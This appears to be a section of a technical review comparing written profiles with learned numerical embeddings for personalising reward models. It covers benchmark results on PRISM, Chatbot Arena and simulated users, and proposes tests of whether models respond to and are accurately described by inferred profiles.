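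The numerical methods had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the judges, they trained on other PRISM users. They could therefore have learned what participants generally like, as well as how to use a particular person's history. Yet even the best numerical method in each column scored 3 to 13 points lower than the fine-tuned reward model with no user information.

Ryan and colleagues trained that reward model on the much larger unfiltered datasets, which gave it an advantage. The filtered training group for Chatbot Arena contains only 23 people, which is very few for learning a space of human preferences, so the low scores there don't show that embeddings are a poor way to represent a user.

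### EpiPersona: from comparisons to shared codes

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a hybrid method that tries to combine the advantages of numbers and text. It prompts a language model to infer the lasting preference behind each past choice, much as SynthesizeMe does. It then takes a list of numbers from inside the model, rather than a written inference, and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook that all users share. The codebook has 256 codes for PRISM and 64 for Chatbot Arena. A set of codes represents each user, so two people who made similar choices about different subjects can share codes.

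One version, EpiPersona-B, uses the codes to score answers. Another, EpiPersona-A, uses the codes and the new conversation to write a description of what the user probably wants in that conversation, which a separate judge then uses. Zhang and colleagues trained EpiPersona-A on descriptions of users' preferences that a large language model wrote after seeing which answer each user chose. EpiPersona-A learns to produce such descriptions without seeing the choice.

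Zhang and colleagues tested EpiPersona-B on the same PRISM and Chatbot Arena users as Ryan and colleagues. They probably copied their GPO and VPL figures from the earlier paper, since the numbers are identical. They added LoRe, MRM and their own shared reward model to the comparison.

| | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | Arena 3B | Arena 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 56.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
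| LoRe | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| MRM | 55.7 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| EpiPersona-B | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |

EpiPersona-B scores highest in every column, but its lead over the shared model is clearly larger than the error only on PRISM with the 3-billion-parameter model, where it leads by 3.7 points. The table omits PAL, which had scored 60.6% on Chatbot Arena with the 3-billion-parameter model.

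The weakness of the shared model matters more than the ranking. It scored 14 to 17 points lower than Ryan and colleagues' version on Chatbot Arena and 5 to 7 points lower on PRISM. Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained it on the filtered data, which contains about 300 comparisons for Chatbot Arena and 6,400 for PRISM. VPL and EpiPersona-B look useful compared with this baseline, but not compared with a shared model trained on all the available data.

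GPT-OSS-120B, used as the judge, was 59.4% accurate on PRISM with EpiPersona-A's descriptions, 57.3% with SynthesizeMe and 56.3% with no user information. On Chatbot Arena the figures were 66.1%, 64.9% and 64.4%, differences well within the margin of error. Without the codebook, EpiPersona-A's accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.6%, about the same as with SynthesizeMe.

The codes may help most when a new conversation differs from the user's earlier ones. EpiPersona's accuracy was 4.3 points lower on unfamiliar conversations than on familiar ones, compared with 14 to 18 points lower for SynthesizeMe and another method based on written descriptions. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars for this comparison. EpiPersona-A also writes a new description for every conversation, while SynthesizeMe's profile stays fixed, so part of the difference may come from adapting to the conversation.

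### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues found much larger differences on simulated users. They gave every method four past comparisons and used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, as the reward model. The written-profile method was PLUS, which trains a profile writer together with the reward model.

| | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
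| Raw examples | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

P-TTT was also the most accurate with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. But VPL and GPO, which also represent users numerically, did no better than PLUS, so the results don't show that numerical representations are generally better than written ones. P-TTT's accuracy depended on what it learned from the history. When Wang and colleagues replaced its update with one designed to predict the next words of a text, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%.

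Text may be at a disadvantage when the reward model is very small, because the model has to read eight past answers or a profile, infer what the user likes and apply that to a new answer. P-TTT and MRM make part of this inference with a fixed calculation, so the model needs less reading ability. Ryan and colleagues' smallest judge, with 3 billion parameters, also gained almost nothing from examples or profiles.

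The rules behind the simulated users also suit the two leading methods, P-TTT and MRM. In UF-P-2, the two users choose opposite answers on every pair, and P-TTT's formula produces equal and opposite changes from opposite choices, as this dataset requires. PersonalLLM's users score answers with a weighted sum of ten reward models, which resembles MRM's combination of shared reward functions. Human preferences might not follow either pattern.

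The histories are also unusually easy to learn from. Wang and colleagues draw all of them from a pool of 100 pairs per dataset and use the same pool for training and testing, so a model can learn what the choice on each pair indicates about a user. Because Chatbot Arena visitors write their own prompts, a new user's history there consists mostly of pairs that are not in the training data.

### Why the rankings differ between papers

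PLUS scored 51.8% on UF-P-2 in Wang and colleagues' experiments but 69.4% when tested by Nam and colleagues, who developed it. Both used a reward model with half a billion parameters. The test sets probably differ, because the reward model with no user information scored 49.9% in one and 58.1% in the other, but this difference is too small to explain the whole gap. PLUS can be sensitive to its training settings, and researchers usually have more practice tuning their own method than its rivals, so PLUS may also have trained less successfully in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

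In both papers, VPL scored within a point of the shared reward model on both UF-P datasets. However, Nam and colleagues found that a user embedding reached 100% on their simple dataset of cat and dog lovers. Embeddings can evidently capture an obvious preference from a few comparisons but have trouble with a subtle one.

Judge prompts also affect the results. With no information about the user, Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 56.7% of the Chatbot Arena targets in Ryan and colleagues' experiments and 64.2% in Zhang and colleagues'. This 7.5-point difference is larger than most of the gains that either paper reports for personalisation.

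### Results with long histories

Numerical methods can work very well with enough data from each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on PersonalLLM, P-SOUPS and TL;DR. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the study used data from its five most active annotators. The table gives accuracy in percent with the most training data, 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons.

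| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Three similar past comparisons as raw examples | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| GPO | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Embedding learned for each known user | 88 | 68 | 86 |

The method in the last row learns a list of numbers for each user during training, along with a reward model shared by all users. It beat the separate reward models by 2 to 6 points, probably because users with something in common could help train the shared model.

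The benefit of personalisation depends heavily on how much users disagree. On P-SOUPS, where users disagree about nearly every pair, the best method beat the shared model by 37 points. For the human annotators, the gain was 4 points. A majority vote of those annotators matched each one's choices 81% to 87% of the time, although each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. The best model reached only 68%, so it could have improved a lot by learning what the group agreed on.

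These results provide little evidence about profiles, because Dong and colleagues didn't test any. They gave the raw examples to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which did no better than chance with them and is much weaker than the judges in later experiments.

The results for VPL suggest posterior collapse. On PersonalLLM, its accuracy for each of the eight users matches the shared model's to two decimal places. Both score 35% for the user who most often disagreed with the others, compared with 71% for a separate reward model and 81% for GPO. Average accuracy can therefore hide poor results for the users whom a personalised model is supposed to help.

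Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", in which personalising a reward model damages its general abilities. They took a reward model that already performed well on RewardBench, a standard test, and trained it further on each dataset. They report up to 20% "safety misalignment", but their results don't support blaming personalisation for it. Safety accuracy was lower with one model shared by all users than with separate models for each user on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, it fell from 92% to 70% with the shared model and to 82% with the separate models. Reasoning accuracy on P-SOUPS fell from 84% to 58% with the shared model and to 77% with the separate models. The damage seems to come from further training on these preferences, whether or not the model is personalised.

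Adding a profile to a judge's prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage the model in this way. The profile could still lead the judge to prefer an unsafe answer for that user.

### Adding new users

| Representation | What happens when a new user arrives | Training on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | A language model writes a description | Optional with a prompted judge |
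| VPL, GPO or VRF | Trained networks process the history | Required |
| PAL, LoRe or PReF | A search finds a few weights | Required |
| MRM | The user's weights change in a few steps | Required |
| P-TTT | Each comparison changes the weights by a formula | Required |

The clearest practical advantage of written profiles is that a developer can start using them with no preference data. With data from many users, GPO can adapt quickly under favourable conditions. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with new PersonalLLM users, it reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, the same as separate models trained on the full data. Training the shared model further on the same 30 comparisons lowered its accuracy from 74% to 71%. But these simulated users never contradict themselves, and 30 comparisons is about four times what the median Chatbot Arena user provides.

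### Computation

P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to score a batch of 32 samples in Wang and colleagues' tests. This was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the raw examples and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning a model for each user. They didn't time a short written profile, which would also avoid most of the computation needed to read examples. SynthesizeMe makes many language model calls to prepare a profile, but it does this only once per user.

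The size of the reward model can matter more than how it represents the user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that scoring a set of draft answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much compute as writing them. Their alternative, a network with 1 to 30 million parameters, scores drafts about 10,000 times faster. It reads the answering model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's profile or past texts, and each draft, so a user embedding can be made from a written profile.

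### Moving between models

Ma and colleagues' small network works only with the model whose internal representations it was trained on. User embeddings have the same limitation. A PAL weight of 0.7 can't be interpreted without the prototypes, and a VPL vector is useless to a reward model that wasn't trained with it. A developer who changes the reward model has to train the new system and recalculate every user's embedding, which requires keeping the original histories. A written profile can be put directly into the new model's prompt, although a profile writer trained jointly with one reward model may produce text that works poorly for others.

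### Privacy

Learned embeddings are harder to read than written profiles, but they aren't necessarily more private. Zhang and colleagues warn that learned representations may reveal political beliefs, health conditions or socioeconomic status, even if the user never stated them. Someone with access to the model could look for such patterns by comparing a user's embedding with other people's. Anyone can read a leaked written profile without this analysis, and a developer who uses a commercial judge must send the profile to another company.

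A system can delete the raw conversations after computing a written profile or an embedding, but it then can't recompute either one for a new model. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping user-specific numbers on the person's own device or adding random noise to them. None of the experiments above measures how much an attacker could learn from a profile compared with an embedding.

### Reading and correcting the representation

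If Petra's profile says "likes short answers", she can replace it with "likes plain words, at any length". She couldn't edit a VPL vector this way, because it may have no single number that corresponds to length. Weights in reward factorisation are easier to adjust if the shared reward functions have clear meanings, but learned functions often don't. Petra could still correct a numerical representation indirectly, by choosing a long, plain answer over a short, technical one. In the simplified form of P-TTT, a developer could also remove a mistaken comparison by subtracting its contribution.

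Petra could read the text that EpiPersona-A produces, but editing it would not change the codes behind it. If the codes wrongly indicated that she likes short answers, the mistake could return in her next conversation even after she corrected the text.

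## Does the reward model respond to the description it is given?

Petra can correct a written profile, but her correction is useful only if it changes the reward model's scores. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this, because a model that ignores the profile can still predict many choices from views of quality that most users share. A direct test is to change the profile, keep the prompts and answers fixed, and check which predictions change.

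### Four tests on 100 comparisons

Suppose a user's profile is "Wants short answers and dislikes jokes", and the user's choices in 100 target comparisons always fit it. In 60, the answers have the same length and no jokes, but one is more accurate. In 30, the answers are equally accurate, but one is shorter. In the other 10, the only difference is that one answer contains a joke.

Reward models A and B both predict 76 of 100 choices correctly, but only B uses the profile. A gets 54 of the 60 choices about accuracy right, and 22 of the other 40. B is worse at recognising accurate answers and gets only 42 of the 60 right, but it gets 34 of the other 40.

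Four changes to the profile can tell them apart. The table shows how many of an ideal model's predictions would change.

| Test | New profile | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse it | "Wants long answers and enjoys jokes" | 40 | 60 |
| Change one statement | "Wants short answers and enjoys jokes" | 10 | 90 |
| Paraphrase it | "Prefers brief, serious replies" | 0 | 100 |
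| Remove it | None | 30 | 70 |

The last row assumes that most people prefer the longer answer and dislike the joke. Without a profile, the model should predict the average person's choice, so adding a profile should change the prediction more for users with more unusual preferences.

When we reverse the profile, none of model A's predictions change. It would still be right 72% of the time for a user who fits the new profile, so even its accuracy on the reversed task barely reveals the problem. The flip rate, the share of initially correct predictions that change when they should, shows it clearly. If model B changes 31 of the 34 correct predictions about length and jokes, its flip rate is 91%, while model A's is 0%.

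We also need to count the predictions that change when they shouldn't. A model that reversed all 100 predictions would have a perfect flip rate, but it would reject every accurate answer it had previously picked. Changing one statement in the description is a good test for this error. For example, a model might respond to "enjoys jokes" by favouring longer, chattier answers, even though the statement about length hasn't changed.

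Counting flips in the predicted winner misses smaller effects. If the short answer leads by 2.2 points with the profile and by 0.4 without it, removing the profile lowers its predicted chance of winning from 90% to 60% but doesn't change the predicted winner. Comparing the score differences would detect this. A judge that samples its reasoning can also pick different winners on an identical prompt. If two runs with the same profile disagree on 5 of 100 pairs, a paraphrase of the profile that changes 6 predictions is no evidence of a problem.

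These tests could help explain why profiles made no clear difference to the fine-tuned reward models in Ryan and colleagues' experiments. The models may have ignored the profiles, or responded to profiles that contained little useful information. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but reversing the profiles would change many predictions only in the second.

### Reversing the choices in a user's history

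Wang and colleagues ran a reversal test on the simulated users of UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. They gave their reward models four past comparisons as raw examples and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some or all of them without changing the answers.

They used the users' known rules to filter the swapped histories, keeping one only if at least one possible user could have produced it and every such user would choose the other target answer. They then calculated the flip rate for the predictions that had been correct with the original history.

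With raw examples, the average flip rate was 14.05%. P-TTT, which updates the model's weights on each past comparison, had a flip rate of 77.81%.

The models given raw examples did use the history. On UF-P-2, adding it raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, and the Llama model's from 49.55% to 99.81%. But on new targets, the two models reached only 53.3% and 51.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on cues that were easier to use than the labels, such as which questions the user had asked before.

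Such cues can help a model memorise training examples even if they contain no information about the user. All the histories come from the same pool of 100 pairs, so the questions in a history don't indicate whether the user prefers honesty or helpfulness. But there are about 3.9 million ways to pick four pairs from 100, and the UF-P-2 training set has only 7,516 examples, so almost every history is unique. A model could learn that a particular history goes with a particular winner, which would explain near-perfect accuracy in training and near-chance accuracy on new examples.

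On UF-P-2, accuracy on new targets is a fairly good measure of responsiveness. Its two users always disagree, so reversing every label in one user's history produces a history the other user would have given, and a model that makes the same prediction for both is right only half the time. Accuracy is a less useful measure on UF-P-4, where a model with no user information already scores 58%. Raw examples raised this to 60%, which could reflect modest use of the labels, but the flip rate was only 20.8%.

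P-TTT's high flip rate is partly a result of its design. In the simplified model with one adjusted layer, reversing every label also reverses the effect of the history. If the model without a history favours an answer by m points and the history adds d points, reversing the labels changes the lead from m + d to m − d. With m = 0.5 and d = 1, the lead falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the prediction flips. With d = 0.3, it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the prediction stays the same. A high flip rate therefore shows that the history often outweighs the model's general preferences. P-TTT's higher accuracy on new targets is evidence that the history does so in the right direction.

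Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the half-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added instruction to compare the chosen and rejected answers and reward the traits the user preferred. The flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, where accuracy also fell by 1.7 points.

The reversal test used raw examples, not written profiles. Wang and colleagues included PLUS, which uses written profiles, in their accuracy comparison but not in this test. A profile may be easier to use because it states the direction of the preference in words, whereas a model given raw examples has to match each label to the right answer and infer what the chosen answers have in common. In support of this, Nam and colleagues' reward model did almost 10 points better on UF-P-2 with the user's true preference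 in words than with raw examples.

Language models that write answers can also have trouble using raw feedback. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025) tested whether such models adapt their answers to a user's past feedback. In its artificial tasks, any candidate answer could be the preferred one, depending on the feedback history. Models without special training had trouble inferring the preferences from that history.

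### Do ratings change in the direction the profile implies?

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether their trained reader model's predictions reflected the meaning of the written profiles it was given. For each item that people had rated, they ran the reader with 100 different profiles and selected two that led to very different predictions. They then gave an observer model, Gemini, the item, the two profiles and the two sets of predicted ratings, and asked it to match each profile to its predicted ratings. If the reader's predictions changed for reasons unrelated to the profiles' meaning, the observer would be right half the time.

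One item asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. One profile prioritized the collective good and the other individual liberty. The reader gave "moral" a probability of 92% with one profile and "immoral" a probability of 94% with the other. The observer should match the "moral" prediction with the liberty profile.

| Dataset | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 96.3% |
| DICES (harmful chatbot conversations) | 95.5% |
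| OpinionQA (American opinion survey) | 94.8% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 91.7% |
| Habermas-Likert (British opinions) | 89.8% |
| PRISM (choices between chatbot answers) | 80.0% |

This is good evidence that the reader can use the ordinary meaning of a profile. Sorensen and colleagues trained the reader but not the profile writer, so training could not have produced a private code between the two models.

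The researchers selected the profiles that changed the predictions most, so the results don't show how often an ordinary profile changes a prediction. The two profiles may also differ in many ways, and the reward model needs to pick up only one of these differences to respond correctly. For example, it could respond to a statement about liberty and ignore the rest of the profile. Checking for this would require a test that changes one statement at a time.

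The PRISM result is the most relevant to reward models and also the lowest. It may be harder to tell from a profile which of two chatbot answers someone would prefer than whether they would object to an insult. The PRISM reader also had much less training data than the readers for the four large datasets.

### Turning a history into criteria

On *Personalized RewardBench*, giving the judge the user's actual criteria raises accuracy from 70–75% to 98–99%. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, of which 767 are about arts and entertainment, 989 about lifestyle and 1,074 about society. Each question comes with criteria that describe what the user wanted from the answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The gain is very large, but the task is easy for a judge that has the criteria, because they determined how the two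 answers differ.

The researchers intended both answers to be equally good by general standards, but human ratings suggest a small difference. On a five-point scale, the preferred answers scored 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. The gap was much larger on the user's own criteria, at about 4.9 versus 1.5. The difference in general quality may help explain why judges pick the preferred answer well over 50% of the time without knowing anything about the user. The researchers attribute the judges' accuracy mainly to criteria that most people would share, such as a wish for practical advice. Writing style also gives some information, since a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time.

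The researchers then replaced the true criteria with two kinds of information that a real system might have. The first was the user's history, which consisted of ten relevant past questions and their accompanying explanations. Adding this history to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate than with no user information. The second was a set of criteria that another language model inferred from the new question and the history. With these inferred criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

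This supports writing down what the user wants before scoring, but the criteria writer had more than a few examples to work from. The researchers trained it on the true criteria for other users' questions, of which LaMP-QA has about 24,000. It could have learned from these what people usually want from an answer to each kind of question. The histories also contain no choices between answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons would be harder or easier to use.

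Raw histories may hurt standard reward models because these models were never trained on such text. To test this, the researchers trained five kinds of reward model with and without a profile. The training users came from Chatbot Arena, and a language model wrote their profiles from the questions they had asked, not the answers they had chosen. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three subjects.

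| | 3B, without | 3B, with | 8B, without | 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

Profiles raised accuracy in six of the ten cases and lowered it in four, so training with profiles didn't ensure that they helped. Every result is far below the roughly 98% that a judge reached with the true criteria. The differences are hard to interpret because the Bradley-Terry model "without" a profile still received some other context about the user. The "SynthesizeMe" model also differs from the original method, because it is a trained reward model that receives the profile as a list of numbers.

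A long profile may cause a similar problem if most of it is irrelevant to the new question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, studied this with 152 people's answers to a questionnaire about 19 values, such as security and achievement. They multiplied each value's importance to the person by its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1) and gave the language model the two highest-scoring values. For example, a value with an importance of 0.7 and a relevance of 1 would rank above one with an importance of 1.2 and a relevance of 0.5. The model's answers reflected the person's priorities better when it was given these two values than when it was given all 19. The experiment was about writing answers, so whether a reward model would also benefit is untested.

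### Explicit profiles and retrieved memories

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete description of an invented person, so the models did not have to infer a profile. They started from 20 real user profiles, expanded them with a language model and selected 200 for the benchmark. Each of the 8,298 test cases contains a question and two answers, and the model has to pick the answer that suits the person better. Nine human evaluators, who also had the profile, determined the correct choice. The benchmark is suitable for testing whether a model responds to the description, because the correct choice depends on the profile and not on a real user's unknown tastes.

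The researchers compared three conditions: the full profile, a selection of texts the person had supposedly been interested in ("memories"), and no information about the person. Models did best with the profile on every type of question, and usually did about as well with the memories as with no information. In one example, a person from the cold northeast of China asks what to eat after skiing, but the system retrieves only text about a weight-loss diet.

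GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy with the profile, at 80.0%. The best conventional reward model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 79.0%. These figures don't measure how much the models used the profile, because many of the preferred answers can be recognised without it. For the questions written for a specific person, the table compares GPT-4.1 with a rule that always picks the answer with the higher verbosity score from another reward model.

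| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the profile | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| More verbose answer | 84% | 70% | 61% |

GPT-4.1's lead is only 6.5 to 8 points. Many of the easy cases pair a personalised answer with a general one, and personalised answers tend to be more detailed. A model could therefore score well by picking the answer that sounds more personal, even if the details suit someone else. Reversing statements in the profile would expose this, but Tao and colleagues don't report such a test.

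### Training on pairs whose winner reverses

The most direct remedy is to train the reward model on pairs of answers whose winner depends on the profile. Each pair appears twice, with a different profile and the opposite winner. If the model ignores the profile, it has to give answer A the same probability p both times, and its average loss is:

loss = −½ × (ln p + ln(1 − p))

Without using the information that differs between the two copies, the model can't reduce its loss below 0.69, which it reaches at p = 0.5. On ordinary data in which 80% of users prefer the same answer, a model that ignores the profile can reduce its loss to 0.50, so it has less to gain from learning how individuals differ.

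For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples of this kind. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the better essay contains verified facts about nutrition and history, while under the other it considers the economic effects on the food industry. The ranking of the same two essays can reverse when the criterion changes.

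Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefited from such descriptions but sometimes didn't fully use them. After training on the reversible pairs, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters used the descriptions better than GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its advantage extended to other datasets, including versions of RewardBench and Chatbot Arena with added descriptions, so it had learned more than the style of its training examples.

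Models did best with a specific criterion for the prompt, less well with a description of the situation, and worst with a single user profile that had to cover every prompt. This is consistent with the results for inferred criteria in *Personalized RewardBench*. Success with specific criteria may therefore overstate how well a reward model would use a general profile like "likes short answers".

Personalised training data isn't enough to teach a reward model to use a profile if the preferred answer never changes with the profile. Tao and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had written the preferred answer with a profile and the rejected one without, plus 3,632 pairs that differed in general helpfulness. Overall accuracy on PersonaFeedback rose from 50.4% to 69.6% for a small Qwen model and from 50.3% to 72.5% for a small Gemma model. But training on the general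 pairs alone raised Gemma's accuracy to 66.1%. And because the personalised answer always wins in the other pairs, a model can learn to favour personalised writing whether or not it matches the profile.

Reversible pairs also have a weakness, as Wang and colleagues' raw examples illustrate. UF-P-2 consists of pairs on which the two users disagree, yet the models learned to fit the training data while hardly using the labels. If each training profile has unique wording, a model could memorise profiles in the same way. Using each profile with many different pairs, and paraphrasing it, would make memorisation less useful. Testing the model on unseen profiles would show whether the training had worked.

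The training data should also include pairs whose winner stays the same when the profile is reversed. Otherwise, the model may learn to always follow the profile, and prefer a short but wrong answer for someone who likes brevity. In the example with 100 comparisons, the 60 pairs that differ in accuracy would serve this purpose.

Even a perfectly responsive model depends on the profile being right. Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on the error that separates the two problems. Let m be the true difference between the user's scores for two answers, and let m̂ be the reward model's estimate with a given profile. Then:

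|m − m̂(inferred profile)| ≤ |m − m̂(true profile)| + |m̂(true profile) − m̂(inferred profile)|

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model had the true profile, and better training can reduce it. The second is the effect of replacing the true profile with the inferred one. Suppose m is 2, and a responsive model estimates 1.5 with the true profile and −0.5 with a mistaken one. The mistake increases its error from 0.5 to 2.5 and makes it predict the wrong winner. A model that ignores profiles and always estimates 0.3 has an error of 1.7 in both cases but predicts the right winner.

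## Is an inferred profile true of the user or merely plausible?

A wrong profile can change a responsive reward model's scores as much as a right one, so we need a way to tell them apart. People who call a profile accurate may be making any of four claims. Suppose Petra's profile is "likes short answers", but she actually cares about plain words.

| Claim | How to check it | Does Petra's profile pass? |
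|---|---|---|
| The profile sounds right | Ask a reader whether it is believable | Yes |
| It fits the history | Compare it with her six past choices | Yes |
| It predicts new choices | Compare it with choices the profile writer hasn't seen | Yes, as long as the shorter answer is also the plainer one |
| It names what drives her choices | Change only the length of an answer and see whether her choice changes | No |

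Pairwise accuracy tests only whether a profile predicts new choices. Suppose Petra picks the plainer answer 90% of the time regardless of length, and the shorter answer is also the plainer one in 90 of 100 new pairs. "Likes plain words" predicts 90 of her choices correctly. "Likes short answers" predicts 82, including only one of the ten where the shorter answer is not the plainer one. A typical Chatbot Arena user has about two target comparisons, so there is an 81% chance that neither would contain such a conflict, in which case the true profile and the false one would get the same score.

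A choice between a long, plain answer and a short, technical one would help distinguish the two profiles. If both are equally likely at first and Petra picks the long, plain answer, the probability that she cares about plain words rises to 90%. A second such choice raises it to about 99%. But these choices show only which feature matters more to her. To find out whether each feature matters at all, we would show her two answers of the same length with different vocabulary, then two with the same vocabulary and different lengths.

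Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their value profiles. Several sets of values could explain a person's ratings, and the model that writes the profile may pick one of them arbitrarily.

A profile can also name the right feature and give the wrong reason for it. Petra may be a lawyer who is tired of jargon, while her profile describes "a non-specialist who needs everyday words". Both descriptions predict that she prefers plain words, but the mistaken one could lead a judge to favour an answer that explains what a lease is.

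### Why a believable profile is weak evidence

Language models can write a believable profile for almost any choice. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) gave models pairs of answers and had them describe a user who would prefer the answer annotators had chosen, and another who would prefer the one they had rejected. GPT-4o then read each description and judged which answer that user would prefer. It picked the intended answer less often when the description was written for a rejected answer, but with the largest Llama model writing the descriptions, the difference was only 6 percentage points.

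The researchers conclude that some people could have good reasons to prefer the rejected answers. This is encouraging for personalisation, but it also means that a convincing explanation of Petra's choice is little evidence about Petra, because the model could have explained the opposite choice almost as well.

People are also poor at recognising whether a description is specific to them. In the Barnum effect, also called the Forer effect or personal validation effect, people accept a general description as accurate about themselves. Researchers have studied it in astrology and personality tests. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study of the effect using fictitious predictions attributed to AI. Participants found positive predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful.

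Inferred profiles are often general and flattering. Of the ten profiles that Ryan and colleagues print for one PRISM user, at least five describe someone curious or open to new ideas. Few people would object to this description of themselves, and it does little to help a judge choose between two answers.

"Values clear answers" may be true of Petra, fit her history and predict her next choice, but it may be equally true of everyone else in the dataset. To find out whether a profile is specific to one person, we also have to check how well it fits other people.

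### Comparing profiles with what users said they wanted

Ryan and colleagues made such a comparison with PRISM, whose participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini read a participant's statement and an inferred profile, either that participant's own or a random user's, and decided whether the two were a strong match. The table gives the share of pairs it called a match.

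| Model that wrote the profiles | Own user | Random user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 26.5% | Less than 26.5% |
| Llama 8B | 50.2% | 46–47% |
| Llama 70B | 56.1% | 46–47% |

Only the 70-billion-parameter model's profiles matched their own users significantly more often than they matched random users. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the profiles have "reasonable overlap with users' actual preferences", but a profile could overlap just as much with a stranger's preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model's profiles matched their own users almost twice as often as the 3-billion-parameter model's did. But their match rate with random users was also about 20 points higher, so most of the improvement came from profiles that suit more people.

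Even with the largest model, a match is only weak evidence that a profile and a statement come from the same person. Suppose the two are equally likely to come from the same person or from different people. If GPT-4o-mini calls them a match, the probability that they come from the same person rises from 50% to only about 55%.

A match with a random user can be correct. One PRISM participant wanted the AI to be kind, respectful and truthful, as many other people presumably would. If Petra's profile mentions respect and accuracy, it could be true of both her and this participant. The gap between the two match rates therefore measures how distinctive the profiles are, not what share of them are true. If the profiles contained only true statements about what everybody wants, there would be no gap.

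Mistakes by GPT-4o-mini could also hide real differences. Its instructions define a match as agreement with "several" of the user's stated preferences, a strange requirement when the user may have written only one sentence. If GPT-4o-mini recognised 80% of true matches and 80% of true mismatches, a real gap of 16 points would shrink to about 10, roughly the gap for the largest model.

A better test would be to give GPT-4o-mini one profile and statements from two users, and ask it which user the profile describes. A tendency to answer "match" wouldn't affect the result, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Human readers could check a sample of its decisions.

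The users' statements are an imperfect standard as well. In PRISM, what participants said was important in the survey agreed only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. If Petra wrote "I want thorough answers" and then picked the shorter answer every time, a profile that correctly described her choices would fail a check against her statement. The statements are still useful evidence from outside the history, because participants wrote them before they saw any answers.

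Ryan and colleagues also plotted the profiles, placing those with similar text close together, and found that people from the same demographic groups didn't clearly cluster. They suggest that the profiles capture traits other than demographics, but the plot would look the same if the profiles contained little information about individuals.

### Do stated and inferred preferences contain the same information?

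Zhang and colleagues' preliminary test with OpenAI's o3 lets us compare inferred profiles with what PRISM users had said about themselves. The table shows how much each kind of information raised o3's accuracy above its 62.4% baseline.

| Information about the user | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| General self-description, such as "I value honesty" | 0.8 points |
| The user's ratings of what mattered in past choices | 1.2 |
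| Profile inferred by o3 | 1.6 |
| The user's description of how a chatbot should respond | 1.8 |
| The last three together | 3.8 |

An inferred profile was about as useful as the user's own instructions. Combining the profile with the user's statements gained 3.8 points, close to the 4.6-point sum of the three separate gains. This suggests that the profile and the statements contain mostly different information, since a profile that only repeated the statements wouldn't have added to their gain. It would also help to explain why so few profiles clearly matched the statements in Ryan and colleagues' check.

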